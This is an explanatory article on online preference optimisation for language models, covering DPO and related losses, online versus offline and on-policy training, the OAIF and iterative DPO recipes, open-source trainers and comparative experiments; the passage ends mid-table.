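# Online preference optimisation: training language models on preferences over their own current responses

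## What preference training is, and what online and on-policy mean

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements of which response to a prompt is better. Developers use it late in a model's development, once the model can write fluent text and follow simple instructions. In the offline form, they collect the judgements before this training begins. In the online form, the model writes new responses during training, and an annotator judges them as they appear. The annotator can be a person, another language model, a purpose-built scoring model, or the model being trained.

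In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the training that follows pretraining into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches format and basic instruction following. Preference fine-tuning mostly shapes style and subtle tastes that are hard to write down as rules. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. These categories overlap, because a correct answer and a wrong one can also form a preference pair.

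### From demonstrations to scores

In SFT, someone supplies a good response to each prompt, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in that response. Multiplying the token probabilities for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model writes $y$ when it sees $x$. Researchers call the model, seen as this distribution over responses, the policy.

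Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert demonstration. Preference training therefore uses comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen ($y^+$) and the other as rejected ($y^-$).

A pair says which response won and nothing about by how much. To get from wins to scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the scores fix the odds:

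$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time; a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. Giving each response a single score rules out annotators preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, though real groups of people sometimes do.

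A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$ over the collected pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

With scores in hand, the obvious next step is to push the policy towards high-scoring responses. Doing only that goes wrong, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

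$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model, frozen. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models have the same distribution and grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is only accurate on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

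The traditional way to maximise this objective is reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The whole pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its classic algorithm is PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which clips the objective to remove any gain from moving a probability far from its old value. PPO also trains a value model to predict how well the policy will score, and this model is often as large as the policy, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

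### Getting rid of the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation is short, and much of the later material uses it.

Start with the objective for a fixed reward. Its solution is the reference model with each response reweighted by its score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

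where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this expression back in. The objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first is at its largest, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The formula is no use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

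$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference written entirely in terms of two language models. Put the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the policy that makes the observed labels most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

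$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. It replaces the reward model's score, so no separate reward model is needed.

A modest gain in confidence on one pair can involve a large change in the policy. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. For the implicit rewards to predict the label with 73% confidence, they must differ by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means the policy has to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000. Spread over a response of 100 tokens, that is a change of about 10% in each token's probability.

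DPO's match with RLHF depends on the Bradley-Terry model fitting the data, and *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows where this fails. If one response always beats the other, Bradley-Terry can fit this only with an infinite gap in score. The best policy then gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty stops working. Real preferences are rarely that extreme, but small samples can make them look so. If annotators favour a response 80% of the time, three labels out of three will favour it about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), and with a single label per pair, the data always look certain. The separately trained reward model in RLHF tends to underfit such labels, which happens to protect against this problem, but DPO has no separate reward model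 and so loses that protection.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), aims at the probability of winning, which can't exceed one, instead of a score that can grow without limit. A third loss, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), uses a simple margin. All three depend on a single quantity, the amount by which the policy has widened the gap between the two responses relative to the reference model:

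$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}$$

In the form that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, use, the losses are:

- DPO: $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$
- IPO: $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$
- SLiC: $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta h)$

DPO always rewards a wider gap, but by less and less as the gap grows. IPO has a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalises the policy for overshooting it. SLiC stops rewarding a wider gap once the gap reaches $1/\beta$. Because $\beta$ means different things in the three losses, a value that suits one is not a basis for choosing a value for another. Guo and colleagues chose 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC, which puts IPO's target at a gap of 0.5 and SLiC's stopping point at 500.

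*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapted the earlier SLiC method to human preferences. Its loss compared the raw log-probabilities of the two responses and added an ordinary SFT term to keep the policy near its starting point. Because the loss used no reference model, there was no need to hold a second copy of the model in memory.

### When the labels arrive, and who wrote the responses

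None of these three losses determines where the pairs come from. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) run the IPO loss both offline and online with the same settings. The offline run draws its responses from a fixed dataset, while the online run samples them from the policy as it trains.

That comparison involves two separate choices, when the responses are labelled and which model writes them. Training is offline if the labels exist before it starts, and online if the annotator supplies them while it runs. It is on-policy if the current policy wrote the responses, and off-policy if another model or an older version of the policy wrote them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two choices, but much of the literature conflates them, understandably, because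 training on a ready-made dataset is usually both offline and off-policy. In online AI feedback (OAIF), the method of Guo and colleagues, a prompted language model labels pairs of responses from the current policy at each step, so training is both online and on-policy. Their formal definition of online learning even requires that the current policy write the responses, although they concede that online training could be off-policy if it mixed in older data.

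| | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | DPO on a ready-made preference dataset | No lasting case: pairs from the starting policy are on-policy for the first update only |
| Online | Iterative and semi-online DPO, from the second update after each refresh | OAIF and other fully online DPO; GRPO with fresh samples at each update |

In each round of iterative DPO, the latest model writes a new batch of responses, the annotator labels them, and the model trains on the whole batch. Semi-online DPO does the same with shorter rounds. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts all of these methods on one scale using $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Fully online training has $s = 1$ and offline training has $s = \infty$. Semi-online runs with $s$ set to 5, 10 and 100 gave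 results close to those of fully online training. The paper's offline run used pairs written by the starting model, so it belongs in the top-right cell for the first update and in the top-left cell after that.

Guo and colleagues count iterative DPO as on-policy. Under the strict definition, it is on-policy only at the first update of each round, and how much this matters depends on how far the policy moves before the next round. PPO also often makes several updates on one batch of responses, and it corrects for the small mismatch between the current policy and the one that generated them.

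RLHF is online even though people usually label all their pairs before the reinforcement learning begins, because the reward model then scores new responses as the policy generates them. Tang and colleagues also base both runs in their comparison on the same set of human-style preference data, which the offline run uses directly and the online run uses to train a preference model. Any advantage for the online run therefore can't come from extra human labels.

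The frozen reference model is also separate from the model that writes the responses. In the definitions of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), online training samples responses from the latest policy each round, while the penalty still measures distance from the original policy. Some practitioners also refresh the reference model, but online training does not require this.

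### Two ways for a dataset to stop fitting

Offline training can suffer from two mismatches between the data and the policy. The initial shift exists before training starts, because the responses in the dataset, often generated by a different model, differ from those the starting policy would generate. The gradual shift develops during training, as each update moves the policy further from where it began. It occurs even when the starting policy generated the dataset.

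To check that the initial shift is real, Guo and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, as the policy. They compared the log-probabilities it gave to its own summaries and to those of a stronger model, PaLM 2-S. GPT-2 Large gave clearly lower log-probabilities to the PaLM 2-S summaries, and the difference between its own chosen and rejected summaries was small by comparison. This result is unsurprising for two such different models, and it doesn't measure any harm to training.

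In theory, the DPO loss would lead to the same policy whoever wrote the responses, provided that Bradley-Terry held and the dataset contained unlimited comparisons covering every possible response. Actual datasets hold only a handful of responses per prompt. The loss determines the policy on those few, and the rest depends on generalisation. That includes the responses the policy has newly learned to give, which the dataset doesn't cover.

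In the SLiC-HF experiments, this mismatch made training much less stable but perhaps did little harm to quality. Zhao and colleagues trained a summarisation model either directly on 64,000 human comparisons of other models' summaries, or on the starting model's own summaries, ranked by a model trained on those comparisons. The directly trained policy wrote longer and longer summaries and never converged, while the policy trained on the starting model's summaries did converge. When they stopped the direct run at its best point, its summaries beat human-written references 82.9% of the time, against 82.4% to 86.2% for the other approach. The higher figures in that range are hard to trust because they came only when the ranking model was also the judge.

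Developers can reduce the initial shift with little extra work. Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from the model that generated the dataset's responses or, if that model is unavailable, first fine-tuning on the chosen responses so that the starting policy resembles it. Neither step addresses the gradual shift, which only fresh responses can fix directly. Using a reward model to label those responses doesn't fully remove the mismatch. If the reward model was trained on an old dataset, it has to score responses unlike any it has seen, so the mismatch moves from the policy to the annotator.

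*Large Language Model Post-Training* argues that off-policy data also has an advantage, because another model's responses can expose the policy to behaviour it would almost never produce, though the policy's own samples are better for correcting the mistakes it makes.

### Stability, cost and quality

Methods for preference training differ on three counts that often pull against each other.

Training is stable when it makes steady progress without breaking down. Lanchantin and colleagues saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, responses shrink to almost nothing, and entropy collapse, meaning that the policy put nearly all its probability on one next token at each step and so rarely sampled alternatives. Responses that keep getting longer are another warning sign.

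Annotation cost is the number of judgements a run needs times the price of each, which covers wages for human annotators or computing for models. Offline training incurs this cost once and can reuse the labels. Online training needs new judgements for as long as it runs, and it also has to generate the responses. If the annotator is a reward model, the cost includes the preference pairs used to train it.

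Final quality is how good the finished model's responses are, by a standard other than the one it trained on. For open-ended tasks, the usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Ideally it is corrected for length, since both human and model judges tend to favour long answers. For mathematics, the measure is accuracy. Tang and colleagues plot the win rate against KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far training has moved the model, so that methods can be compared at the same distance. On all four of their datasets, the win rate first rose with distance and then fell, for both online and offline methods. This is over-optimisation. Past some point, the policy scores better with the annotator but gets worse at the task, so a developer can't use the annotator's score to decide when to stop training.

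## The basic training loop, step by step

The simplest way to train on preferences online is to keep the DPO loss as it is and give it pairs that the policy has only just written. This is what Guo and colleagues do in OAIF. Their loop needs a set of prompts, an SFT model to start from, an annotator and a loss, but no preference dataset. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt from the set.
2. Sample two responses to it from the current policy.
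3. Ask the annotator which response is better. Mark that one as chosen and the other as rejected.
4. Compute the loss on this pair, with the frozen SFT model as the reference model.
5. Update the policy, then go back to the first step and sample from the updated policy.

For summaries, the annotator's prompt contains descriptions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, the original text, two summaries, and a request for the number of the better one. Guo and colleagues take the probabilities the annotator assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", rather than a written answer, and rescale them to sum to one.

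Language models tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the training loop queries the annotator twice, once with each order, and averages the two results. Suppose the annotator gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. With only one query, the winner would depend on the order. The average is 0.6, so A becomes the chosen response.

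The main DPO runs used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, reached after 150 warm-up steps. With batches of 128 prompts, each step took 256 new responses and 256 annotator queries, because the annotator judged each pair in both orders. The sampling temperature was 0.9, so the responses came from a slightly sharpened version of the policy, in which likely tokens are a little more likely. Guo and colleagues saw the model's behaviour change after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 labelled pairs.

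### One update by hand

Suppose training has been running for a while and the annotator has just labelled a pair. The log-probability of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so even a likely response has a fairly large negative number:

| | Policy | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −42 | +2 |
| Rejected response | −45 | −44 | −1 |

The policy's log-probability is 2 higher than the reference model's for the chosen response and 1 lower for the rejected one, so $h = 2 - (-1) = 3$. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives a margin of 0.3, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.55$, down from 0.69 at the start of training.

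The update follows the gradient of this loss with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction: raise the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is a weight between zero and one. It equals the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the annotator would have picked the other response. For this pair it is 0.43, down from 0.5 at the start, and it keeps shrinking as the margin grows:

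| Margin $\beta h$ | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly or barely separate. OAIF uses each pair once, so the weight on a new pair shows how well the implicit rewards predict the annotator's choice on text the policy has not trained on. In an offline run with several passes over the data, weights also shrink because the policy trains on the same pairs repeatedly.

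The chosen response can become less likely even as the margin grows. The loss depends only on a difference, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both responses can lose probability while their ratio shifts towards the chosen one. If later updates took the chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −43 and the rejected one's from −45 to −52, the margin would rise to 0.7 and the loss would fall to 0.40, yet the policy would now be less likely than the reference model to give the chosen response. The lost probability goes to other responses. Nobody judges those in an offline run, but in an online run the policy will probably sample some of them before long, and the annotator will then judge them.

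### What the gradient leaves out

In an online run, the policy's parameters affect the loss in two ways. They set the log-probabilities in the loss, as in offline DPO, and they determine which responses the policy samples and hence which pairs the annotator labels. OAIF ignores the second effect and computes the gradient as though the responses and labels were fixed data. In code, a stop-gradient on both the sampling and the labelling blocks differentiation through them.

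Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, write out the full gradient. For a pair $y_1, y_2$ sampled from the policy, it has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell \; \nabla_\theta \log\big(\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

OAIF keeps the first term and drops the second for practical reasons. Text is discrete, so one can't differentiate through a sampled response. Estimating the second term from samples would require the noisy policy gradients of reinforcement learning, which usually need a value model as well. Dropping the term also means that no gradient has to pass through the annotator, so anything that can return a choice can do the labelling, including a person or a model behind a commercial API.

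Keeping the dropped term would also change what the policy is trained to do. Minimising the loss would then make the policy less likely to sample pairs with a high loss, but some pairs have a high loss even under the ideal policy. Two equally good responses have a loss of 0.69, because either is equally likely to win, while a good response paired with a terrible one has a loss close to zero. The full gradient would therefore favour responses much better or much worse than the policy's usual ones, because they make the comparison easy to predict.

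Su, Xie and colleagues (2025) use this in *Trust Region Preference Approximation* to argue that online DPO is biased, because training with the full gradient would generally not stay at the ideal policy even if it got there. They suggest that this bias may explain why online DPO has done worse than PPO on reasoning tasks. I don't think that explanation applies to OAIF, because OAIF doesn't compute the full gradient.

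The term that OAIF does keep can average to zero at the ideal policy. In the worked example, the implicit rewards give the chosen response a 57% chance of winning. The update has a weight of 0.43 when the annotator picks that response, and a weight of 0.57 in the opposite direction when the annotator picks the other one. If the annotator picks that response 57% of the time, the updates cancel on average and the policy stays where it is.

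But this only works if the labels vary with the annotator's uncertainty. OAIF turns the averaged probability into a single winner, so an annotator that gives one response a 57% probability of being better produces the same label every time that pair appears, and the updates keep widening the margin. The online DPO run in the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) avoids this by weighting both possible labels by the annotator's probability.

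Ding and colleagues see the missing term more favourably. They argue that it leads the policy to sample more varied pairs and so to explore more. Their method beat the iterative baselines they tested, but its variants also change where the responses and labels come from, so the gain may have other causes.

Leaving the term out of the gradient doesn't remove the feedback, because every update still changes the next batch of responses. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study training in which the current policy supplies the next round's samples and partly determines its reference model. They prove that with aggressive updates and mostly on-policy sampling, the policy can oscillate if preferences are circular, or collapse towards a few responses if preferences are consistently ordered. They also prove that the policy converges under gentler settings.

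### The original experiment

Guo and colleagues tested the loop in early 2024 with Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now long out of date. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the extra-small version, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The three tasks were TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. The offline runs used DPO on each dataset's human-labelled pairs, while the online runs used only the prompts.

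For each method, they picked the best version of the model from the run and gave its responses to human raters, three per comparison, who scored each response from 1 to 5 and chose the best:

| Task | Online DPO wins | Tie | Offline DPO wins | Mean score, online | Mean score, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
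| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The samples may have been small, since the TL;DR percentages exactly match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses in 91 comparisons, but a 58 to 7 split is very unlikely to be chance. Online training also beat offline training with other methods. On the same task, online IPO won 64.8% of comparisons with offline IPO, and online SLiC won 71.4% of comparisons with offline SLiC.

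Raters also compared four methods at once on TL;DR. They preferred online DPO in 58% of cases, offline DPO in 7%, RLHF in 6% and RLAIF (RLHF with a reward model trained on AI labels) in 3%. The remaining 26% were ties. Online DPO's responses were noticeably longer, which could have raised its ratings, so Guo and colleagues also grouped the responses by length. Online DPO still had the highest average score in each group.

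Another Google model, Gemini Pro, judged each policy against the SFT model as training went on. Offline DPO improved at first and then fell sharply at around step 3,500, while online DPO kept improving and overtook it after step 4,000. On a short run, the offline version would have looked at least as good. Part of the fall may be overfitting to repeated data. By step 3,500 the offline run had processed 448,000 pairs, counting repeats, which would be seven passes over a dataset the size of the 64,000 human comparisons in the SLiC-HF experiments. The fall can't explain the human results, however, because the raters saw the best offline model, not the last one.

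The larger problem is that the offline runs learned from human labels on old responses, while the online runs learned from a strong model's labels on fresh ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the annotator. The same paper has some evidence that the annotator mattered a great deal. When PaLM 2-XS labelled the responses, online DPO beat offline DPO on only 35.8% of prompts, as judged by Gemini Pro. A fair test of fresh sampling has to use the same source of labels for both runs, as Tang and colleagues did.

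### Iterative DPO

In OAIF, the policy, the annotator and the training code take turns at every step, which is awkward to engineer and impractical with human annotators. Iterative DPO does the same work in large batches. The fullest public recipe is in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which starts from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and uses a reward model as the annotator.

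They first fine-tuned the base model on instruction data and separately trained the reward model on a mix of open preference datasets. Then they ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each:

1. The latest policy writes several responses to each prompt, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7 for variety.
2. The reward model scores them all. The best and the worst become the chosen and rejected responses, and the pair goes out if they are identical.
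3. DPO trains the policy on the collected pairs for two epochs, and the resulting model writes the next round's responses.

The paper's algorithm lists 8 responses per prompt, but the paper gives 16 elsewhere, so copying the recipe may require twice as much generation as the algorithm implies. The DPO settings are very close to OAIF's, with a batch size of 128, a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1. At that batch size, two passes over 20,000 new pairs take about 310 updates before the policy generates new responses, compared with one update in OAIF.

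The reference model was always the original SFT model, even in the third round, but the starting point for training changed. Dong and colleagues continued each round from the previous round's model, whereas earlier work had gone back to the SFT model each time and trained on all the data collected so far. This halved the training time, and they saw no loss of quality. At the end, a validation set is used to choose which round's model to keep, since the last isn't necessarily the best.

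Dong and colleagues had also trained a pairwise annotator, which reads two responses together and was better than the reward model at judging reasoning. They still used the reward model. The reward model needs only one pass per response, while ranking eight responses by comparing pairs takes many more passes, and a length penalty is easy to subtract from a single score.

Iterative DPO did better than offline DPO at conversation but made little difference on the other tests. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, the length-corrected win rate was 10.2% for the SFT model, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after iterative DPO. On six tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and truthfulness, the offline and iterative models scored within 1.5 points of each other. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds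 that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO but requires repeated generation and annotation.

Iterative DPO typically takes 3 to 10 rounds of 10,000 to 20,000 samples, while PPO goes through 50 to 100 policy iterations, according to hijkzzz in *unraveling rlhf and its variants engineering insights*.

Newer recipes keep the rounds but change how responses are labelled. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), the latest model writes five responses per prompt, and a prompted language model scores these and a ready-made good response in one query. Comparing every pair in both orders, as OAIF does with its single pair, would take 30 queries. But the six responses always appear in the same order, with the ready-made one last, and nothing corrects for position bias. Each round also reuses up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before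 that.

### What open-source trainers offer

Developers still use online DPO, often as a finishing step. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on a family of small models, describes a reasoning model trained first with reinforcement learning and last with online DPO, to improve its conversation. The developers remove the model's thinking text before the reward model scores a response, so the score depends only on the answer a user would read. Phoenix-VL's developers also used online DPO late in training, and stopped early when their evaluation scores levelled off.

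The closest open-source match to the OAIF loop is Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, in the TRL library. The user supplies prompts, a model and either a pairwise judge or a reward model. The defaults for $\beta$, temperature and learning rate match OAIF's, and the trainer supports the DPO and IPO losses but not SLiC.

Other defaults need checking before a serious run. The trainer uses no warm-up and cuts responses off at 64 tokens, which is long enough for one-sentence summaries but too short for most other tasks. An optional penalty lowers the reward model's score for a response that reaches the limit without finishing. The trainer can also generate responses with vLLM, a program for fast sampling from language models. This matters because generation takes up 80% of RLHF training time, according to OpenRLHF, a competing library.

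To check the trainer, Hugging Face ran it on TL;DR with three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, and a reward model as the annotator. GPT-4 then compared the results with human-written summaries:

| Policy size | SFT | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 21.0% | 42.2% | 54.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 27.0% | 51.7% | 74.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 31.6% | 70.1% | 79.6% |

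This is useful evidence that the code works and that the loop doesn't depend on PaLM 2 or on a prompted annotator.

Hugging Face's advice on monitoring is less convincing. It recommends watching the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and treats a rise in both as a sign that the model is improving. The rewards the trainer logs are implicit rewards. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the implicit reward is approximately $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both rewards can therefore rise just because the policy is moving away from the reference model, even if its responses are getting worse.

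Support for the method is also fairly limited. When Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) came out in March, its stable part covered SFT, offline DPO, reward models, GRPO and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. Online DPO was in the experimental part, where the interface can change without warning, and the example scripts page in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still listed it there in mid-2026. The judge classes had become a little-used legacy feature, so a reward model is now the safer choice of annotator in TRL.

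OpenRLHF offers offline DPO and several reinforcement learning algorithms, but lists no script for online or iterative DPO. sail-sg's *oat llm* implements online DPO, online IPO and methods for choosing which responses to label, but it is a research tool that Hugging Face rates as suitable only for research-scale runs. The code accompanying *RLHF Workflow* last changed in December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*.

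This is less of an obstacle for iterative DPO than for the step-by-step loop, because each round is an ordinary offline DPO run on a new dataset. A developer can generate responses with vLLM, score them with any reward model and train with TRL's stable DPO trainer. Dong and colleagues built their version in much this way, using vLLM for generation and TRL for the DPO step.

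## Deciding whether to generate the data during training

OAIF's human evaluation can't show whether fresh responses are worth the extra resources, because its online and offline runs learned from different annotators. In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training without that difference. Their models are small and old by now, but few later comparisons are as thorough.

### The same labels, online and offline

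Tang and colleagues used four datasets, which were Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For each dataset, the researchers trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel all the pairs. They then treated the golden model's output as the ground truth to measure against.

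The offline run learned directly from these golden labels, while the online run learned from them through a preference model. The preference model and the policy each had 770 million parameters. At the end, the golden model compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts.

Online training had a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, and it generally also did better at equal KL divergence. Its lead was wide on summaries and helpfulness and narrower on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the lead, since the offline results were the best from several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online runs used a single configuration.

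The result is puzzling, because the online run had no extra golden labels to learn from. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations.

### Five explanations for the gap

An online run produces a far wider range of responses than a fixed dataset holds, so they looked at data coverage first. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the saved pairs offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, the same pairs gave a win rate hardly better than the ordinary offline data did, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online run. Performance dropped only when the shuffling was heavy. The timing of a pair therefore seems to matter more than its presence in the data, because a comparison is most useful while the policy still writes responses like the two in it.

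Another possible explanation was that the offline responses were poor. To test this, they had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. A new policy trained offline on these pairs ended only slightly ahead of the SFT model, even though the responses it learned from were far better than its own. In tests with other combinations of response sources, offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model or resembled its output. This suggested that the problem was distance from the SFT model's output. Widening the quality gap between the two responses didn't help by itself.

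The explanation based on classification found little support. A policy trained with IPO or DPO is also a classifier, because its implicit rewards rank any two responses. The separate preference models ranked responses more accurately than the offline policies, with training accuracies of 70% to 90% against a peak of about 70%. If better ranking led to better writing, improving the policy as a classifier would close the gap between offline and online policies. But among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate were almost uncorrelated. The online policies ranked the dataset's pairs with slightly less than 50% accuracy, yet wrote better responses than the offline policies.

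A policy can learn to rank responses without learning to write them, because the loss can fall even while both responses in a pair become less likely. The dataset's chosen responses lost probability in all the runs, and most of all in the offline ones. An offline policy can therefore become good at ranking text that it will hardly ever write, so accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which is commonly monitored during offline DPO, is a poor guide to the quality of its responses. In an online run, the pairs consist of text that the policy does write, so a shift in their probabilities directly changes its next responses.

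Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, SFT on the better response of each pair. With this loss, online training kept its lead on most datasets but not on Chatbot Arena, and the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. This suggests that stale pairs hurt training mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of the rejected response, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

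Finally, they increased the policy to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly. The gap between online training and training on the same data shuffled shrank much faster on two of the three tasks, so the timing of the pairs may matter less for larger models. Today's models are far larger than 11 billion parameters, and how far this trend continues is unknown.

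The finding about closeness is probably the most useful one for developers, because it suggests a compromise that takes fewer resources than online training. The starting model writes the response pairs once, and the developer has them labelled and trains on them offline. This imitates the first stage of an online run. Most later studies of "on-policy data" test this compromise, or a few rounds of it, rather than OAIF's step-by-step sampling.

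### Models that learn more from other models' responses

Later work found that the result reverses for some models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either a fixed dataset or the model's own responses in each round. The fixed responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which many models answer the same prompts. The same open preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair.

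The three models started with different amounts of training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a finished chat model, Zephyr-7B had been through SFT only, and Phi-2 was a small model with 2.7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage-point change in each model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from one round of training. The last column shows how often the model's own responses beat the dataset's before that round.

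| Starting point | Gain from the dataset | Gain from own responses | Own responses' share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | +3.1 | +9.5 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3 after a round on the dataset | +0.1 | +12.8 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3 after a round on its own responses | +2.3 | +10.5 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr | +12.7 | +5.6 | 0.40 |
| Zephyr after a round on the dataset | +3.0 | +12.5 | 0.66 |
| Zephyr after a round on its own responses | +8.5 | +5.5 | 0.58 |
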